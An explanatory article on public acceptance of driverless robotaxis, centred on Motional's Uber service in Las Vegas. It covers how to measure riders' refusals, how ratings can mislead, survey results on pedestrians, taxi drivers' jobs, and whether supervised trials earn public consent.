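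Motional's driverless service in Las Vegas started with fewer than a dozen cars and did not cover the airport or highways, according to CNA's *Hyundai-backed Motional launches driverless robotaxis on Uber in Las Vegas*. Remote staff can advise the cars but never drive them. Motional's cars have covered more than a million autonomous miles in the city, but the company would not disclose how many were driverless.

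Riders learn that Uber has matched them with a robotaxi before they get in, according to dpa-AFX's *Uber, Motional Debut Driverless Robotaxi Rides In Las Vegas* (2026). Each offer therefore tests whether a rider will accept a driverless car. The price is the same either way, so riders have no financial reason to accept or refuse. Neither Uber nor Motional appears to have published how many people refuse.

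Uber could collect enough answers quickly. If 60% of riders accepted the supervised car and 55% accept the driverless one, Uber would need about 1,500 offers from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten cars that each provide 15 rides a day, it would make that many offers in about a week.

Ratings alone could mislead because people who refuse a ride don't rate it. In a hypothetical case, 600 of 1,000 people accept a supervised car and give it an average of 4.7 stars, while only 400 accept a driverless one and give it 4.9. The average rating rises even though the service has lost a third of its passengers. Researchers would need to combine ratings with refusals and with cancellations after the car arrives, preferably for the same riders with and without a safety driver.

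Riders may also refuse a driverless car for other reasons, such as an inconvenient pick-up point or wanting help with luggage. A nervous rider may accept one anyway if switching means a long wait. Riders can raise their chances of getting a driverless car through their app preferences, so those who receive offers may be keener than the average customer. Waymo had opened a driverless service in Las Vegas in September, so some riders may have been used to an empty driver's seat before Motional's operator left. A fair comparison would account for waiting times and who received the offers, or randomly assign supervised and driverless cars for a few weeks.

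The right to refuse should make the change easier to accept, because nobody who books an ordinary ride has to accept a robotaxi. It also protects the company from angry reviews by passengers who didn't want one. The in-car support addresses the worry of being stuck with nobody to ask, which the volunteers in Salzburg shared. But a help button reassures people only if someone answers promptly, which did not always happen in Wuhan. Motional could show whether its support works by publishing how long passengers wait for an answer.

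### People who never chose to take part

Pedestrians and cyclists are not asked in an app whether they accept a driverless car. Only 22% of the adults in Batur and Pendyala's survey felt comfortable walking or cycling near one, slightly fewer than the 24.7% who felt comfortable riding alone in one. But roughly one in five said they would be more willing to cross in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one.

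Campaign groups have found stronger concern. In a poll for Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, 81% of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, but only 42% were very concerned (*New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The group wants stricter rules, and "concerned" can cover anything from mild unease to outright opposition.

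Familiarity with robotaxis doesn't make people approve of every company equally. In a poll by the advocacy group Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States, 36% of people in Austin considered autonomous vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston, according to FOX 7 Austin. But 73% of people in Austin, where Tesla launched its robotaxis, wanted the state to revoke Tesla's authorization until the company could show that its service was safe.

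National polls include too few emergency workers to represent their views. Records of blocked streets and of dispatchers' calls to robotaxi companies, such as those from San Francisco's power cut, are a better guide to their objections. Passenger ratings don't show whether a car delayed an ambulance.

Taxi drivers could lose work even if driverless cars are safer. More than 60% of British people polled by YouGov expected driverless vehicles to harm jobs, according to Auto Express, and the GMB union has asked for a transition plan, possibly with a fund for affected drivers. Keeping safety drivers would preserve some work until the company removed them, though perhaps not for current taxi drivers.

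### Does a supervised stage earn consent?

None of these polls appears to ask directly whether the law should require a human on board. Cox came closest, finding that 61% of people who had never used a robotaxi were uncomfortable riding without a human driver. Someone can feel that way about their own trips without wanting to ban driverless rides for everyone else. In the poll for Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, 61% said minimum government safety standards would address their concerns, so many people might accept an empty driver's seat if they trusted the rules.

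A company can argue that a supervised stage earns public consent because people get used to seeing the cars every day while someone can still intervene. If so, opposition should fall during that stage and stay low after the safety drivers leave. The opposing argument is that people accept the cars because a driver is inside, so a supervised stage only postpones their objections, and opposition should jump when the driver leaves.

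No published series of polls follows the same residents from supervised trials into driverless service. San Francisco gives some support to the argument that people who accept supervised cars may not accept driverless ones. Officials there complained mostly about stalled cars, which a safety driver could have moved, so residents who had seen only supervised cars had little chance to discover the problem that later bothered them most.

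Trials with safety drivers can also lose public acceptance. Fear of autonomous vehicles rose ten points after the Tempe crash, which happened with a safety driver at the wheel, although other events may have contributed to the rise.

Las Vegas is better suited to studying passengers than the wider public, because few residents will notice when Motional removes the operators from fewer than a dozen cars in a city where other companies already run driverless ones. A city where all the autonomous cars still have safety drivers would be a better place to study public opinion. Researchers could survey the same residents, including people who never ride, before the trial, during it and after the drivers leave.

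Three in four people in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transportation, whether or not they had ridden in a self-driving car. Companies could have safety drivers record each time they move a car that would otherwise have blocked the road, and publish the counts before removing the drivers. Residents would then have better information for judging the driverless service and having a say in it.
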